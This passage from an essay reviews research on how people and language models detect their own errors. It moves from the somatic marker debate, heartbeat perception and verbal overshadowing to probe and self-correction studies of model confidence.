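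Tiago Maia and James McClelland suspected that players knew more than such open questions brought out. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, had 20 students play with the original questions and 20 with more specific ones. The second group rated each deck and named the one they would choose if they had to keep to it for the rest of the game. They also estimated how much each deck paid, how many cards in ten carried a loss, and how large the average loss was. From these estimates the researchers calculated what a player should expect from each card:

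expected result = win − (losing cards in ten ÷ 10) × average loss

A player who thinks a deck pays $100 on every card and costs $1,250 on one card in ten should expect to lose an average of $25 per card ($125 − $100), and so should avoid the deck.

Most players in the second group could identify one of the better decks from the first time they were asked, after 20 cards. They reported the better strategy more reliably than they followed it, and nearly everyone who chose well on a given trial could also say which deck was better. The researchers defined the better decks as those that had paid best in the player's own experience so far, because decks A and B are ahead early in the game. The students who answered the original questions produced much the same results as in 1997, so the earlier players probably seemed ignorant because of the questions they were asked. Maia and McClelland add that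 being able to report something does not prove that it guided the choice.

In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied that their theory was about whether an emotional signal is present, not what players know. They also argued that conscious knowledge could not have caused the sweating, because the sweating started while players had at most a hunch. Maia and McClelland (2005) answered that at least 80% of their players knew by the 50th card that the $50 decks were the good ones, and that no significant difference in sweating had appeared before then. This seriously weakens the claim that the bodily reaction came first, because the original experiment never established the order statistically.

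To learn whether knowledge or sweating comes first, researchers need to measure both in the same people. *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge* (Fernie and Tunney, 2013) measured them in 32 people, half of whom got the original questions and half the specific ones. Most could tell the better decks from the worse ones after about 40 cards, and only then began to clearly favor them. Until then, sweating before a choice did not differ significantly between good and bad decks. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that sweating warns people before they know anything, though the averages leaned in the direction Bechara's team had reported, and 32 people may be too few to detect a small difference.

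The players' knowledge was also cruder than Maia and McClelland's results suggest. Most rated every deck negatively, and their estimates of what they would win or lose were poor, but they rated the bad decks, A and B, worse than C and D, which was enough to choose well. Players' skin responded more strongly to losses from the bad decks before they could report which decks were bad, but only in players who could do so later. Bodily reactions to losses may therefore play some part in learning, even if they do not act as an early warning.

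It is also unclear whether sweating before a choice signals that the choice is bad. In the original game, the bad decks also had the most variable results. Maia and McClelland describe how Tomb and colleagues changed the payoffs so that the good decks varied most. Players then sweated more before choosing from the good decks, but still preferred them. Treating sweating as a warning of a bad deck would therefore have worked only in the original game. Bechara's team suggested that the sweating reflected a positive feeling in the changed game and a negative one in the original. If so, a person could not tell from sweating alone whether to take a card, and would need some other bodily signal that nobody has identified.

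The patients remain the best evidence for Damasio's theory, because some of them knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway. But they may have had trouble abandoning a choice that had been paying off. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards so that decks A and B no longer looked good at the start, patients with the same kind of damage did about as well as healthy players. Bechara and colleagues reply that dropping a choice also requires an emotional "stop" signal. On either account, the patients lacked a way of acting on what they knew, which is a different problem from failing to notice an error.

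### Counting heartbeats

If bodily signals help people make decisions, then those who sense their bodies better should decide better. The sensing of the body's internal condition is called interoception, and researchers usually test it with the heartbeat. Kandasamy, Garfinkel and colleagues (2016), in *Interoceptive Ability Predicts Survival on a London Trading Floor*, tested 18 men who bought and sold futures at a London hedge fund, often within seconds or minutes. Each man silently counted his heartbeats over six intervals of 25 to 50 seconds, without feeling for his pulse, while a device recorded the true number. The score compares the two counts:

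score = 100 × (1 − |actual − counted| ÷ average of actual and counted)

Someone who counts 30 of 40 heartbeats scores 100 × (1 − 10/35), or about 71, where 35 is the average of the two counts. The traders averaged 78.2, compared with 66.9 for 48 male nontraders of similar age. Traders with higher scores had made more money over the past year and survived longer in the business. The score accounted for 27% of the variation in profit among 16 traders, and 34% of the variation in years of experience among all 18. Beginners averaged 68.7, about the same as the nontraders, while the most experienced group averaged 85.3. Kandasamy and colleagues suggest that the market weeds out traders who sense their bodies poorly.

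With so few traders, these percentages are very uncertain, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not establish causation. They measured heartbeat perception at rest and did not record what traders felt before a good or bad trade. So even a real link would not show that any trader detected a mistake by feeling his heartbeat.

A bigger problem is that people can score well without feeling their heart at all. Suppose a man's heart beats 70 times a minute, but he believes it beats 60 and counts the seconds instead. In 30 seconds he reports 30 beats when there were 35, for a score of about 85, higher than the average trader's. *Individual Differences in Heartbeat‐Tone Synchronicity Judgments* calls this a failure to guard against false positives and says researchers now use the task less because of it. *Heartbeat perception is causally linked to frontal delta oscillations* also notes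 that prior beliefs about heart rate heavily influence the counts.

Two results from the trading floor bear on this objection. Traders with slower hearts scored higher, which would happen if many of them counted roughly one beat per second, though a slow heart may also be easier to feel. But the 16 medical students in the comparison group averaged only 65.9, despite knowing more about hearts than most people. If guessing the rate were easy, they should have done better, though they may not have known their own resting rates.

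The traders also took a second test, which is harder to pass by guessing a heart rate. In each of 15 trials, they heard ten tones and judged whether the tones coincided with their heartbeats or came slightly later. A few people scored around 90%, but most scored around 60%, or about 9 correct trials. Random guessing would produce a score at least that high 30% of the time. The scores had no relation to counting, profit or survival. This might mean the counting results do not reflect interoception, but the tone test is a weak standard for judging them because it requires people to compare a faint internal beat with a sound, and most people perform near chance.

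### Having a signal, noticing it and reading it

A bodily signal can help a person catch an error only if it occurs, she notices it, and she interprets it correctly. A player may not notice that her palms sweat before she takes a card, or she may notice that she is tense but attribute it to the experimenter watching her. Skin conductance measures only whether the signal occurs, and heartbeat tests at best measure whether people notice it. *Validity and Reliability of the Heart Rate Matching Task* similarly distinguishes between the nerve signals, the sensing of them, and people's beliefs about what they mean.

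People can also be wrong about how well they notice bodily signals. The traders rated their confidence after each count, and these ratings were not significantly related to their accuracy, profits or years of experience. A trader's statement that he trusts his gut is therefore weak evidence that he can sense what his body is doing.

In anxiety, a strong bodily signal can be a false alarm. During a panic attack the heart pounds although nothing dangerous is happening, and many people think they are having a heart attack. The psychologist David Clark argued in 1986 that this misreading drives the attack, because it frightens the person and makes the heart beat faster still. The person may nonetheless perceive their heartbeat accurately. It is less clear whether people prone to emotional difficulties are generally better or worse at sensing their hearts. According to *The Electrocardiogram‐Based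 Phase Adjustment Task (PAT‐ECG)*, researchers still debate how consistent and large such links are, and the answer may depend partly on the test used.

A strong feeling can likewise catch most errors and still be of little use. Imagine an anxious bookkeeper who gets 50 of every 1,000 totals wrong. She feels dread over 90% of her wrong totals but also over 80% of her right ones. That makes 45 hits and 760 false alarms, so only 5.6% of the totals that worry her are wrong, barely more than the 5% she would find by checking at random. A calmer colleague with the same error rate feels uneasy about 60% of his wrong totals and 10% of his right ones. He misses more errors, but 24% of the totals that worry him are wrong. His sensitivity (*d*′) is 1.5, compared with 0.4 for hers.

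False alarms can also put people off good choices. Bechara and colleagues acknowledge that emotions sometimes lead to bad decisions, and that patients without normal emotional reactions do better than healthy people on certain tasks. In one such task, published by Baba Shiv and colleagues in 2005, players could keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss that paid $2.50 for a win, an average return of $1.25. Healthy players grew reluctant to bet after losing, although the odds had not changed. Patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion kept betting and ended up with more money.

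## What detail is lost when a feeling is put into words?

A bookkeeper may feel faintly or strongly uneasy about a total, but the feeling doesn't indicate which digit to recheck. If she says "I think I copied the third figure wrongly", she identifies a place to look, but a listener can't tell how strongly she suspects it. Granularity is the number of different states that a feeling, signal or report can distinguish. Here it has two dimensions: degree, or how many levels of strength a state can have, and how precisely the state identifies its object, the thing that is wrong.

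The example suggests that a sentence identifies the suspected error more specifically than a feeling does, but conveys the strength of the feeling less precisely. This is roughly right for general unease about a long piece of work, but there are many exceptions. People can say "I am 83% sure", although they usually round to multiples of five or ten. Feelings of error are also not always finely graded. For example, participants in Niessen and colleagues' picture-matching task hardly ever chose a "maybe".

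A feeling can be about something specific. In 1966, Roger Brown and David McNeill read students the definitions of rare words. When students felt that a word was on the tip of their tongue, they guessed its first letter correctly more than half the time. When a feeling comes can also show what it is about. A card player whose palms sweat as she reaches for a deck knows which deck she is reaching for. A bookkeeper could use her unease better if it came while she was copying the third figure than if it came when she looked over the finished page.

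### How much four words leave out

Information theory measures the loss in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A signal with *N* equally likely levels carries log₂ *N* bits, so a feeling of doubt with 100 distinguishable levels carries up to log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. A person who reports it with one of four phrases, such as "fine", "doubtful", "probably wrong" and "certainly wrong", conveys at most log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If each phrase covers 25 levels, someone who hears "doubtful" can't tell which of the 25 she felt, so 4.6 bits are missing. The loss is greater if she uses the phrases unevenly. If she says "fine" for 85 of the levels and each of the other phrases for five, her report conveys only 0.85 bits.

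Losing detail about the strength of a doubt matters less than it seems, because people recheck a sum to find out whether it is right. Suppose the chance of an error rises evenly with the doubt, from almost 0% at the lowest level to almost 100% at the highest. The table compares what different reports convey.

| Report | Bits about the level of doubt | Bits about whether the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
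| Exact level out of 100 | 6.64 | 0.28 |
| One of four phrases | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| "Right" or "wrong" | 1.00 | 0.19 |

Describing a doubt with one of four phrases loses 70% of the information about the feeling but only 10% of the information about the error, so most of the detail in a finely graded doubt doesn't help catch a mistake. More information is lost because the doubt is vague about where the mistake is. The diner's bill contained nine digits where she could have slipped: six in the prices, one carried and two in the total. If all nine are equally likely to be wrong, identifying the wrong one conveys another 3.2 bits, which she can't convey by describing the strength of her doubt more precisely.

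The loss from using coarse words is large enough to measure. In 2018, Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded more than 800,000 numerical forecasts of political events to the few levels that phrases such as "likely" express. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate.

A hundred levels is probably too many for a feeling. The psychologist George Miller concluded in 1956 that people can reliably identify only about six tones by pitch when they hear them one at a time, though they can tell far more apart in direct comparison. How finely people can distinguish experiences therefore depends on whether they compare them directly or identify each one on its own.

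### Shades that people see but cannot keep

In 1995 the philosopher Diana Raffman argued that people experience shades for which they have no concepts, and so cannot name them. A person who sees two very similar reds side by side can tell that they differ, so her experiences of them must differ. If she sees one now and the other a minute later, she can't tell whether they are the same red. Raffman holds that having a concept of a shade requires being able to recognize it again, so this person has no concept of either red. For the same reason, a person might notice that she feels slightly less sure of one answer than of another, yet have no way to record either feeling for later.

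Mandik (2010) finds two assumptions behind the argument, one about what people experience when they see the shades one after the other and one about the link between concepts and memory. Both are open to doubt. Comparing shades might sharpen the experience itself, in which case a shade seen alone would have less detail than the same shade beside its neighbor. The philosopher John McDowell questioned the second by pointing out that a person looking at a sample can think of it as "that shade". This gives her a concept while the sample is in view, but it doesn't help her tell anyone about the shade afterward.

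People do discriminate more finely than they remember or categorize, and Mandik, who treats the argument as an empirical one, cites evidence for this from several senses. Bae, Olkkonen and colleagues studied color using delayed estimation, in which people see a color and, after a short delay, pick it out on a color wheel. In a separate task, described in Live Science's *Shady Science*, people who named the colors reliably used five names: blue, yellow, pink, purple and green. They also tended to agree on the best example of each. People's memories of a color shifted toward the best example of its category. One of the researchers, Jonathan Flombaum, told Medical Xpress (2015) that this makes it hard to pick matching paint at a store, because he would remember his greenish-blue wall as bluer than it is.

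People still remember something of the shade itself, though. Bae and colleagues explain their results with a model that combines the category with a noisy memory of the particular shade. By analogy, someone who called an answer "doubtful" an hour ago may still remember roughly how doubtful it felt, but her memory has probably shifted toward a typical case of doubt.

### Ineffability as lost information

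An experience is ineffable if words cannot fully describe it. Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*, define this in the same terms as the worked example. The richness of an experience *X* is its entropy, *H*(*X*), which is the average number of bits needed to specify it. Its ineffability is the uncertainty that remains about *X* when someone knows only the report, *Y*:

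*H*(*X* | *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *I*(*X*; *Y*)

Here *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the information that the experience and the report share. For the 100 levels of doubt and four evenly used phrases, the loss is 6.64 − 2 = 4.64 bits.

Ji and colleagues describe two stages at which detail is lost. The first is in working memory, which holds what a person currently has in mind. Its activity tends to settle into one of a limited number of stable patterns called attractors. Many different paths of activity end in the same attractor, so the attractor contains less information than the path that led to it. The second stage is putting the experience into words. In their model, only the attractor reaches the processes that produce speech, so a sentence cannot convey more about the experience than the attractor does, and it usually conveys less. Someone who reports having seen "a fat cat" leaves out the cat's color,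 its pose and the room around it.

On Ji and colleagues' account, a long enough message could in principle describe an experience completely, even to a listener who knew nothing about the speaker's brain, so no experience is absolutely ineffable. They also expect people to communicate better with those who resemble them, because a similar listener can fill in more of what the words omit.

Settling into an attractor may discard little useful detail. In one experiment that Ji and colleagues cite, Bathellier and colleagues recorded groups of neurons in mice hearing different sounds. Each group's activity fell into one to three patterns, with abrupt switches between them. A classifier given only the patterns that occurred identified the sounds with 86.2% accuracy, compared with 87.3% for one given the full activity. As with the four phrases for doubt, almost all the lost detail was irrelevant,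 in this case to identifying the sounds.

That result also exposes a weakness in equating richness with entropy. Random noise has high entropy, so a feeling that fluctuates for no reason would count as richer than a steady one. Ji and colleagues compare a short sentence with the activity of up to 100 billion neurons, but nobody knows how much of that activity affects experience. They acknowledge that the measure also ignores meaning. If Bob thinks of Beethoven whenever Alice talks about tennis, his thoughts predict hers perfectly, even though he has not understood her. For communication between people, they prefer a measure based on the length of the shortest computer program that could reconstruct one person's experience from the other's.

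A longer-running dispute concerns whether people experience more than they can report. The main evidence is a 1960 experiment by George Sperling, which Phillips describes. People who briefly saw twelve letters could report just over four. But when a signal immediately afterward indicated which row to report, they could name about three letters from any row, which suggests that around nine were still available. Some philosophers conclude that people consciously saw nearly all the letters and lost most of them before they could speak. Others, including Phillips, reject this conclusion. One alternative is that the signal affects how clearly people experience the row.

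Zoltán Jakab, whose view Metzinger and Walde discuss, explains ineffability very differently. He thinks sensory experiences are hard to describe because they have too little structure, not because they contain too much information. A person can describe a crowded street part by part, but a plain patch of red has no parts to list. His explanation seems to fit many feelings of error better than Ji and colleagues' account. If the bookkeeper's unease is only a sense that something is wrong, it doesn't contain the wrong digit, and she can't find the digit by examining the feeling.

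### Fitting words to a felt sense

The philosopher and psychotherapist Eugene Gendlin thought such feelings often contain more than a person can say at first. In *Focusing* (1978), he called a vague bodily sense of a whole situation a "felt sense". He taught people to attend to it, try describing it with a word or image, and check whether that description fits the feeling. The feeling stays the same until the person finds the right description, which brings a distinct relief that Gendlin called a felt shift.

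In one of his examples, a traveler on a plane has a nagging sense that she has forgotten something. She remembers that she never told a friend she would miss her party, but the feeling doesn't ease. It eases at once when she thinks of the snapshots she meant to bring. She couldn't have named the snapshots beforehand, yet she could reject the party as the answer. People with a word on the tip of their tongue similarly reject one wrong word after another.

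Most of the evidence for Gendlin's method comes from psychotherapy. Raters listen to recorded sessions and score how much clients speak from their immediate felt experience rather than recounting events from the outside. Antonio Pascual-Leone and Nikita Yeryomenko pooled ten studies in 2017 and found that clients with higher scores improved more, but the correlation was only about 0.2, which accounts for about 4% of the differences in improvement. Something else may also have caused clients both to talk this way and to improve.

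Even a strong link with improvement would not show that the words were accurate. Relief is a poor test of accuracy because a fluent explanation can feel right and be false. The traveler can check her suitcase for the snapshots, but a client who decides that her tightness is "really about my father" has nothing comparable to check. Petitmengin and colleagues' interviews about swapped photographs come closer to testing accuracy, because the experimenters knew which face each student had chosen. The results suggest that patient questioning can recover details people don't volunteer, but the study didn't test whether anyone can work out what a bodily feeling is about.

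### Emotional granularity

Some people use "angry", "sad" and "anxious" almost interchangeably for feeling bad, while others use each word for a different state. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett calls this difference emotional granularity. Researchers measure it by asking people to rate several emotions many times over days or weeks. A person whose ratings of anger, sadness and anxiety always rise and fall together has low granularity. Barrett and colleagues found in 2001 that people who distinguished their negative emotions more finely also reported regulating them more, especially when the emotions were intense.

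Barrett argues that emotion words help people form distinct emotions, not just label them. The ratings can't establish this, because they infer how well people distinguish emotions from the words they use. Better evidence comes from tests that don't require people to name anything. In 2014, Kristen Lindquist, Barrett and colleagues asked three patients who had lost much of their knowledge of word meanings to sort photographs of faces. The patients made pleasant, unpleasant and neutral piles but did not separate anger from fear or sadness. Jonathan Winawer and colleagues found a similar effect with color in 2007. Russian has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, and Russian speakers told two blues apart faster when the colors had different names. The advantage disappeared when they had to rehearse digits silently, which suggests that they were using the words.

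Distinguishing more finely among emotions might help people catch errors by keeping them from misreading a feeling. In 2013, Daryl Cameron, Keith Payne and John Doris showed people disgusting pictures before asking them to judge unrelated moral questions. The disgust influenced the judgments of people who distinguished poorly among emotions, but not of those who distinguished well. Brief practice at telling emotions apart also removed the influence. This would make sense if people who can identify a feeling as disgust at a picture are less likely to mistake it for moral disapproval. But a 2015 meta-analysis by Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin found that disgust has little effect on moral judgment on average, and perhaps none after correcting for unpublished studies, so the influence in the 2013 study may have been small to begin with.

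Someone who fills in the ratings carelessly will appear to make fine distinctions, and so score high on granularity, because their ratings don't rise and fall together. In 2019, Egon Dejonckheere and colleagues compared many measures of how emotions vary over time, including granularity, and found that they added little to the prediction of well-being once the average level of a person's emotions and how much it varied were known. Granularity probably differs between people, but its benefits are less certain than popular accounts suggest.

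### When a description gets in the way

Describing an experience can leave detail out of the report, and it might also damage the memory itself. Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported in 1990 that people who had described a bank robber from a video were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a lineup than people who had not. They called this verbal overshadowing.

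Later studies usually found a smaller effect, so many laboratories repeated the experiment using a plan they had registered in advance. In *Registered replication report* (Alogna, Attaya and colleagues, 2014), participants watched a 44-second video of a robbery. Half of them spent five minutes describing the robber, while the others listed countries and capitals. Everyone also did a crossword for 20 minutes, and then either picked a face from a lineup of eight or said the robber was not there. By mistake, the first plan put the description before the crossword instead of after it. The researchers noticed this before analyzing any results and ran a second set of experiments in the intended order.

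| When participants described the robber | Laboratories | Original effect | Effect in the replication (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the video, 20 minutes before the lineup | 31 | −22 points | −4.0 (−7.2 to −0.9) |
| 20 minutes after the video, right before the lineup | 22 | −25 points | −16.3 (−20.5 to −12.1) |

The effect is real, but its size depends heavily on timing. Changing the order changed both the time between the robbery and the description and the time between the description and the lineup, so Alogna and colleagues could not tell which mattered. Police rarely need to worry if the harm comes from describing a face just before a lineup, but if it comes from describing a face seen a while ago, it could affect most witnesses, since they seldom give a description immediately.

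It is also unclear whether describing the robber damaged anyone's memory. Among participants who failed to identify him, those who had described him were less likely to accuse somebody else and more likely to say he was absent. The difference was about 12 percentage points in the first set and 15 in the second. Describing a face may instead make people more cautious. Every lineup in these experiments included the robber, so caution could only lower the score. If an innocent suspect had taken his place, the same caution would have prevented false accusations. Researchers would need to test lineups without the robber as well to separate the two explanations.

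### Giving reasons and thinking aloud

People can also distort a judgment by looking for reasons. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students taste strawberry jams and compared their ratings with those of experts. The average correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.11 for students who first analyzed why they liked or disliked each jam, and 0.55 for those who simply rated the jams.

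JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making* attributes the impairment to a focus on noticeable but irrelevant features. A student looking for something to write about a jam may choose "too lumpy" because lumps are easy to describe, and then rate the jam accordingly. The qualities that make it taste good may be much harder to put into words, so they get less weight.

Students who disagree with experts about jam aren't necessarily wrong, and Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) grant that someone might see the new attitudes as better informed and less impulsive. To test whether the change was an improvement, they let people choose a poster to take home. Those who had analyzed their reasons chose different kinds of posters from the others, and were less satisfied with their choice three weeks later. This is a better test than expert opinion because it compares people's judgments with their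 own later feelings.

This does not mean that talking generally harms thought. In *How to Study Thinking*, Ericsson and Simon distinguish speaking one's thoughts as they come from describing or explaining them. They believe the first can leave thinking unchanged, while the second can change it and sometimes make it more coherent. Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best tested this distinction in a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies with almost 3,500 participants. Each study compared people who spoke while working on a task with people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud made almost no difference to performance (average correlation −0.03). People who had to explain their thoughts did better than those who kept silent, but both kinds of speaking tended to slow people down.

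Giving reasons helped in these studies but did harm with jam and posters, probably because the tasks differ. Much of the research on explaining uses puzzles, where a person can state every step that matters. A gap in the explanation then often marks a gap in the solution, as it does when people try to explain how a zipper works. When people explain their judgments of jams or faces, they leave out much of what matters. Giving reasons therefore helps most with errors in a chain of steps and least with errors of taste or recognition.

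Thinking aloud could still harm performance on particular tasks even if its average effect is near zero. Schooler, Stellan Ohlsson and Kevin Brooks reported in 1993 that it made people worse at insight problems, whose solutions tend to come suddenly, but not at problems they could solve step by step. In 2004, Jessica Fleck and Robert Weisberg found no such harm. The studies that Fox and colleagues pooled measured how well people did a task, not how many of their own mistakes they noticed, so the effect of thinking aloud on error detection remains largely untested.

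## Do language models know when their own answers are wrong?

To find out whether a person doubts an answer, a psychologist can ask them or measure something indirect, such as sweat or response time. Researchers can examine more in a language model, at least if its developer has released its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. They can measure the model's doubt using its stated confidence, its token probabilities or a probe of its activations, but these three measures often give different results.

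*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) compared these measures in Gemma 3 4B, a small open Google model with 4 billion parameters. The model answered 1,000 trivia questions, got 57.2% right, and stated its confidence in each answer as a percentage. The table shows how well each measure separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Measure | AUROC |
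|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.554 |
| Spread of the probabilities for the answer's first token | 0.701 |
| Probe on the answer's last token | 0.805 |

The model stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers, so its stated confidence was of little use for telling right answers from wrong ones. The probe did much better, but Cacioli had trained it on 2,000 other answers already marked right or wrong. It may also have relied partly on information available to outsiders. For example, anyone can guess that an answer about an obscure subject is less likely to be right.

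### What token probabilities can tell

Token probabilities are the easiest measure to obtain, because the model computes them anyway. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) tested them on 5,000 trivia questions in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the average log-probability of an answer's tokens as its confidence. The AUROC ranged from 0.760 for Gemma 2 9B to 0.847 for the base version of Llama 3 8B, which was not trained as a chat assistant. Keeping only the more probable half of the answers would raise accuracy from 47.8% to 74.0% with Llama and from 62.7% to 80.1% with Gemma. In all four models, the probabilities were least effective at separating right answers from wrong ones on science and technology questions.

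Earlier versions of this paper also reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence. The July 2026 version withdraws that claim. The program that marked the answers had often rejected right answers that came inside a longer sentence, and some models are wordier than others. It missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. After Cacioli corrected the marks, the rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness, based on only four models, weakened from −1 to −0.80. It was zero on a second set of questions. Marking errors like these can distort any study of confidence, because a right answer marked as wrong makes justified confidence look like overconfidence. Even with the corrected program, about 18% of the answers marked as wrong are right.

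Cacioli also gave up the meta-*d*′/*d*′ ratio for open-ended questions. The ratio assumes a choice between two alternatives, and with open-ended questions it comes out near 1 however good or bad the self-monitoring is.

### Where stated confidence comes from

A model might compute its confidence only when asked, or it might already have done so while answering. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested this mainly in Gemma 3 27B, a model developed by Google DeepMind, where the researchers work. They gave the model a question, its own answer, a line break, and then a request to rate its confidence. Because the model processes text from left to right, its activations at the line break can depend on the question and the answer but not on the request.

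The researchers first worked out how activations differ between answers with high and low stated confidence. Shifting the activations at the line break toward the high-confidence pattern raised the stated confidence, and shifting them the other way lowered it. The same shift just before the answer had no effect. In another experiment, they copied the line-break activations from a question with a low-confidence answer into one with a high-confidence answer. Stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer had not changed. Copying between two high-confidence questions did not produce this drop.

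So Gemma computes at least part of its confidence before anyone asks for it, and later reports it. The report can still be inaccurate. In these experiments, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71, much better than in the 4B model but well below a perfect score of 1.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found one direction in a model's activations that tracks whether its answer is right, even when nobody asks about confidence, and another that controls the confidence it states. The two directions are nearly perpendicular, so moving the activations along one barely moves them along the other. This could explain how a model can contain good information about its accuracy and still not state it.

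Perpendicular directions are weaker evidence than they sound, though. Each activation vector in Gemma 3 27B contains 5,376 numbers, and in that many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. The values along two perpendicular directions can also rise and fall together from one answer to the next.

A probe can also be better calibrated than a model's stated confidence without being better at separating right answers from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) studied EF-8B, a model that answers questions about future events. The probe and the model's stated confidence separated right from wrong forecasts equally well, each with an AUROC of about 0.76. But when the model's stated confidence was 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and when its stated confidence was 75%, it was right 44% of the time. The average gap between confidence and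 accuracy was 9.3 percentage points for stated confidence and 4.4 for the probe. A user could correct most of this miscalibration by relabeling the stated percentages, without looking inside the model.

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that probes could detect that a model was working from corrupted input, but the model's stated confidence reflected only whether its final output looked plausible. By that standard, the diner's 71 would pass, because it is a plausible total for three items on a restaurant bill.

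Training can make stated confidence more informative. Cacioli had Gemma 3 4B answer 2,000 questions ten times each, then trained it to state a confidence that matched how often it had been right. On new questions, the AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.554 to 0.774. But the trained model used almost only two values, 5% and 95%, and its accuracy fell by 7.5 points. The experiment also departed from Cacioli's original plan, which left out questions that the model usually got wrong. Under that plan, the training data contained hardly any examples of low confidence, and the AUROC fell to 0.509. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) likewise reports that training turned confident errors into uncertain ones.

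### A model that checks its own answers

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, asked whether the signal at the line break also helps a model catch its mistakes. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions from TriviaQA and stated its confidence. It then saw each question again with its answer, judged whether that answer was correct, and gave a second answer. The researchers set the temperature to zero so that random token choices could not produce a better answer the second time.

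The model got 75.5% of the questions right at first. It accepted 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. For every 1,000 questions, that works out as follows:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 740 | 15 |
| Wrong answers | 167 | 78 |

Of the answers Gemma rejected, 84% were wrong. But it missed two errors for each one it caught, and 18% of the answers it accepted were wrong. People in Niessen and colleagues' picture-matching task also rarely rejected a right answer but accepted many wrong ones.

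The researchers then looked for what predicts which of its wrong answers the model will reject. Token probabilities did no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.481). Stated confidence scored 0.737, and the best combination of measures that don't use activations scored 0.715. A probe of the activations at the line break scored 0.958. (Elsewhere Kumaran and colleagues report 0.892 for such a probe, which would still be far higher than the other scores.) The line break comes before the instruction to check the answer, so the model's verdict was largely settled before it processed that instruction.

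All the answers in this comparison were wrong, so the probe was predicting which wrong answers the model would reject. The signal at the line break nearly always agreed with the model's verdict, so when Gemma accepts an error, the signal usually predicts acceptance too. These numbers therefore don't show that the model secretly knows about the errors it accepts. Stated confidence (AUROC 0.74) was no better than token probabilities (0.76) at indicating whether an answer was right.

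Kumaran and colleagues interpret the results through Fleming and Daw's second-order model. They treat the token probabilities as the signal behind the answer and the activations at the line break as a partly separate evaluation of it. Their argument that a system with only the first signal could never conclude that it was wrong holds for a choice between two options, but not for trivia. If the best of many possible answers has a probability of 0.2, such a system can still conclude that this answer is probably wrong. The better evidence for a second signal is that the activations predicted which errors the model would reject, while the token probabilities did not.

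This second signal seems to reflect how well an answer fits a question, whoever wrote the answer. Gemma also detected wrong answers that the researchers supplied, with a *d*′ ranging from 2.57 for plausible answers to 5.08 for unrelated ones, compared with 1.67 for its own answers. These scores aren't fully comparable, because a model's own errors are the wrong answers it finds most convincing. Still, they suggest that Gemma reviews its own answers much as it would review anyone's, which is also how Fleming and Daw's equation works, so this self-monitoring isn't clearly introspection.

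### Is the signal used, and can it fix anything?

A probe can read information that the model doesn't use, so Kumaran and colleagues also intervened on the model itself. On 1,000 questions, they replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which nearly eliminated the model's ability to judge its answers (*d*′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09). They then restored the original activations at one position in one layer. Restoring them at the line break brought back about 74% of the lost ability, and restoring them at the last token of the prompt, just before the verdict, brought back all of it. Restoring them at two positions in between had no effect, although probes could also read the coming verdict there.

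The signal at the line break is therefore enough to determine the model's verdict, but the model doesn't need it. Overwriting only the line break had almost no effect, because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information. In one of the middle layers, overwriting that last token alone reduced *d*′ to 0.82, and overwriting both reduced it to 0.31.

Gemma could not always correct the errors it detected. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had accepted, but only about a third of the new answers were right. Stated confidence did not predict which changes would succeed. The probe did slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.614, which is only modest support for the claim that the model internally registers whether it can fix an error. The AUROC was higher, at 0.774, for Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from Alibaba. Overall, Gemma's accuracy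 rose from 75.5% to 79.2% on the second attempt.

### Judging models by what they do

A model asked how sure it is may imitate how people talk about being sure. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided this problem by adapting tests designed for animals, which can't describe their doubts but can decline to answer. In the Delegate Game, a model sees a difficult question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate whose past results it has seen. It should pass on the questions it is likely to get wrong, which Ackerman identified with an earlier test.

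A model could do fairly well by skipping questions that look hard to anyone. Ackerman therefore corrected for features such as topic and length and, where possible, for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. This resembles a comparison with an outside observer, though an observer might notice things the listed features miss. After the correction, the correlation between whether a model had earlier answered a question correctly and whether it chose to answer it was never above 0.3, across 17 models and four sets of questions. When the spread of the model's earlier token probabilities was used instead of its earlier correctness, the correlation reached almost 0.5 in the best model.

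Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to score higher than either it or its teammate would have alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Other models often followed misleading cues. Several were more likely to delegate questions that asked for a number, although they were better than average at those.

Some models were also reluctant to delegate even to a teammate that had never made a mistake, GPT-5 most of all. If a model never hands over a question, it may lack a usable signal of doubt or fail to act on one, and we can't tell which from its behavior. The same is true of people who don't press an error button.

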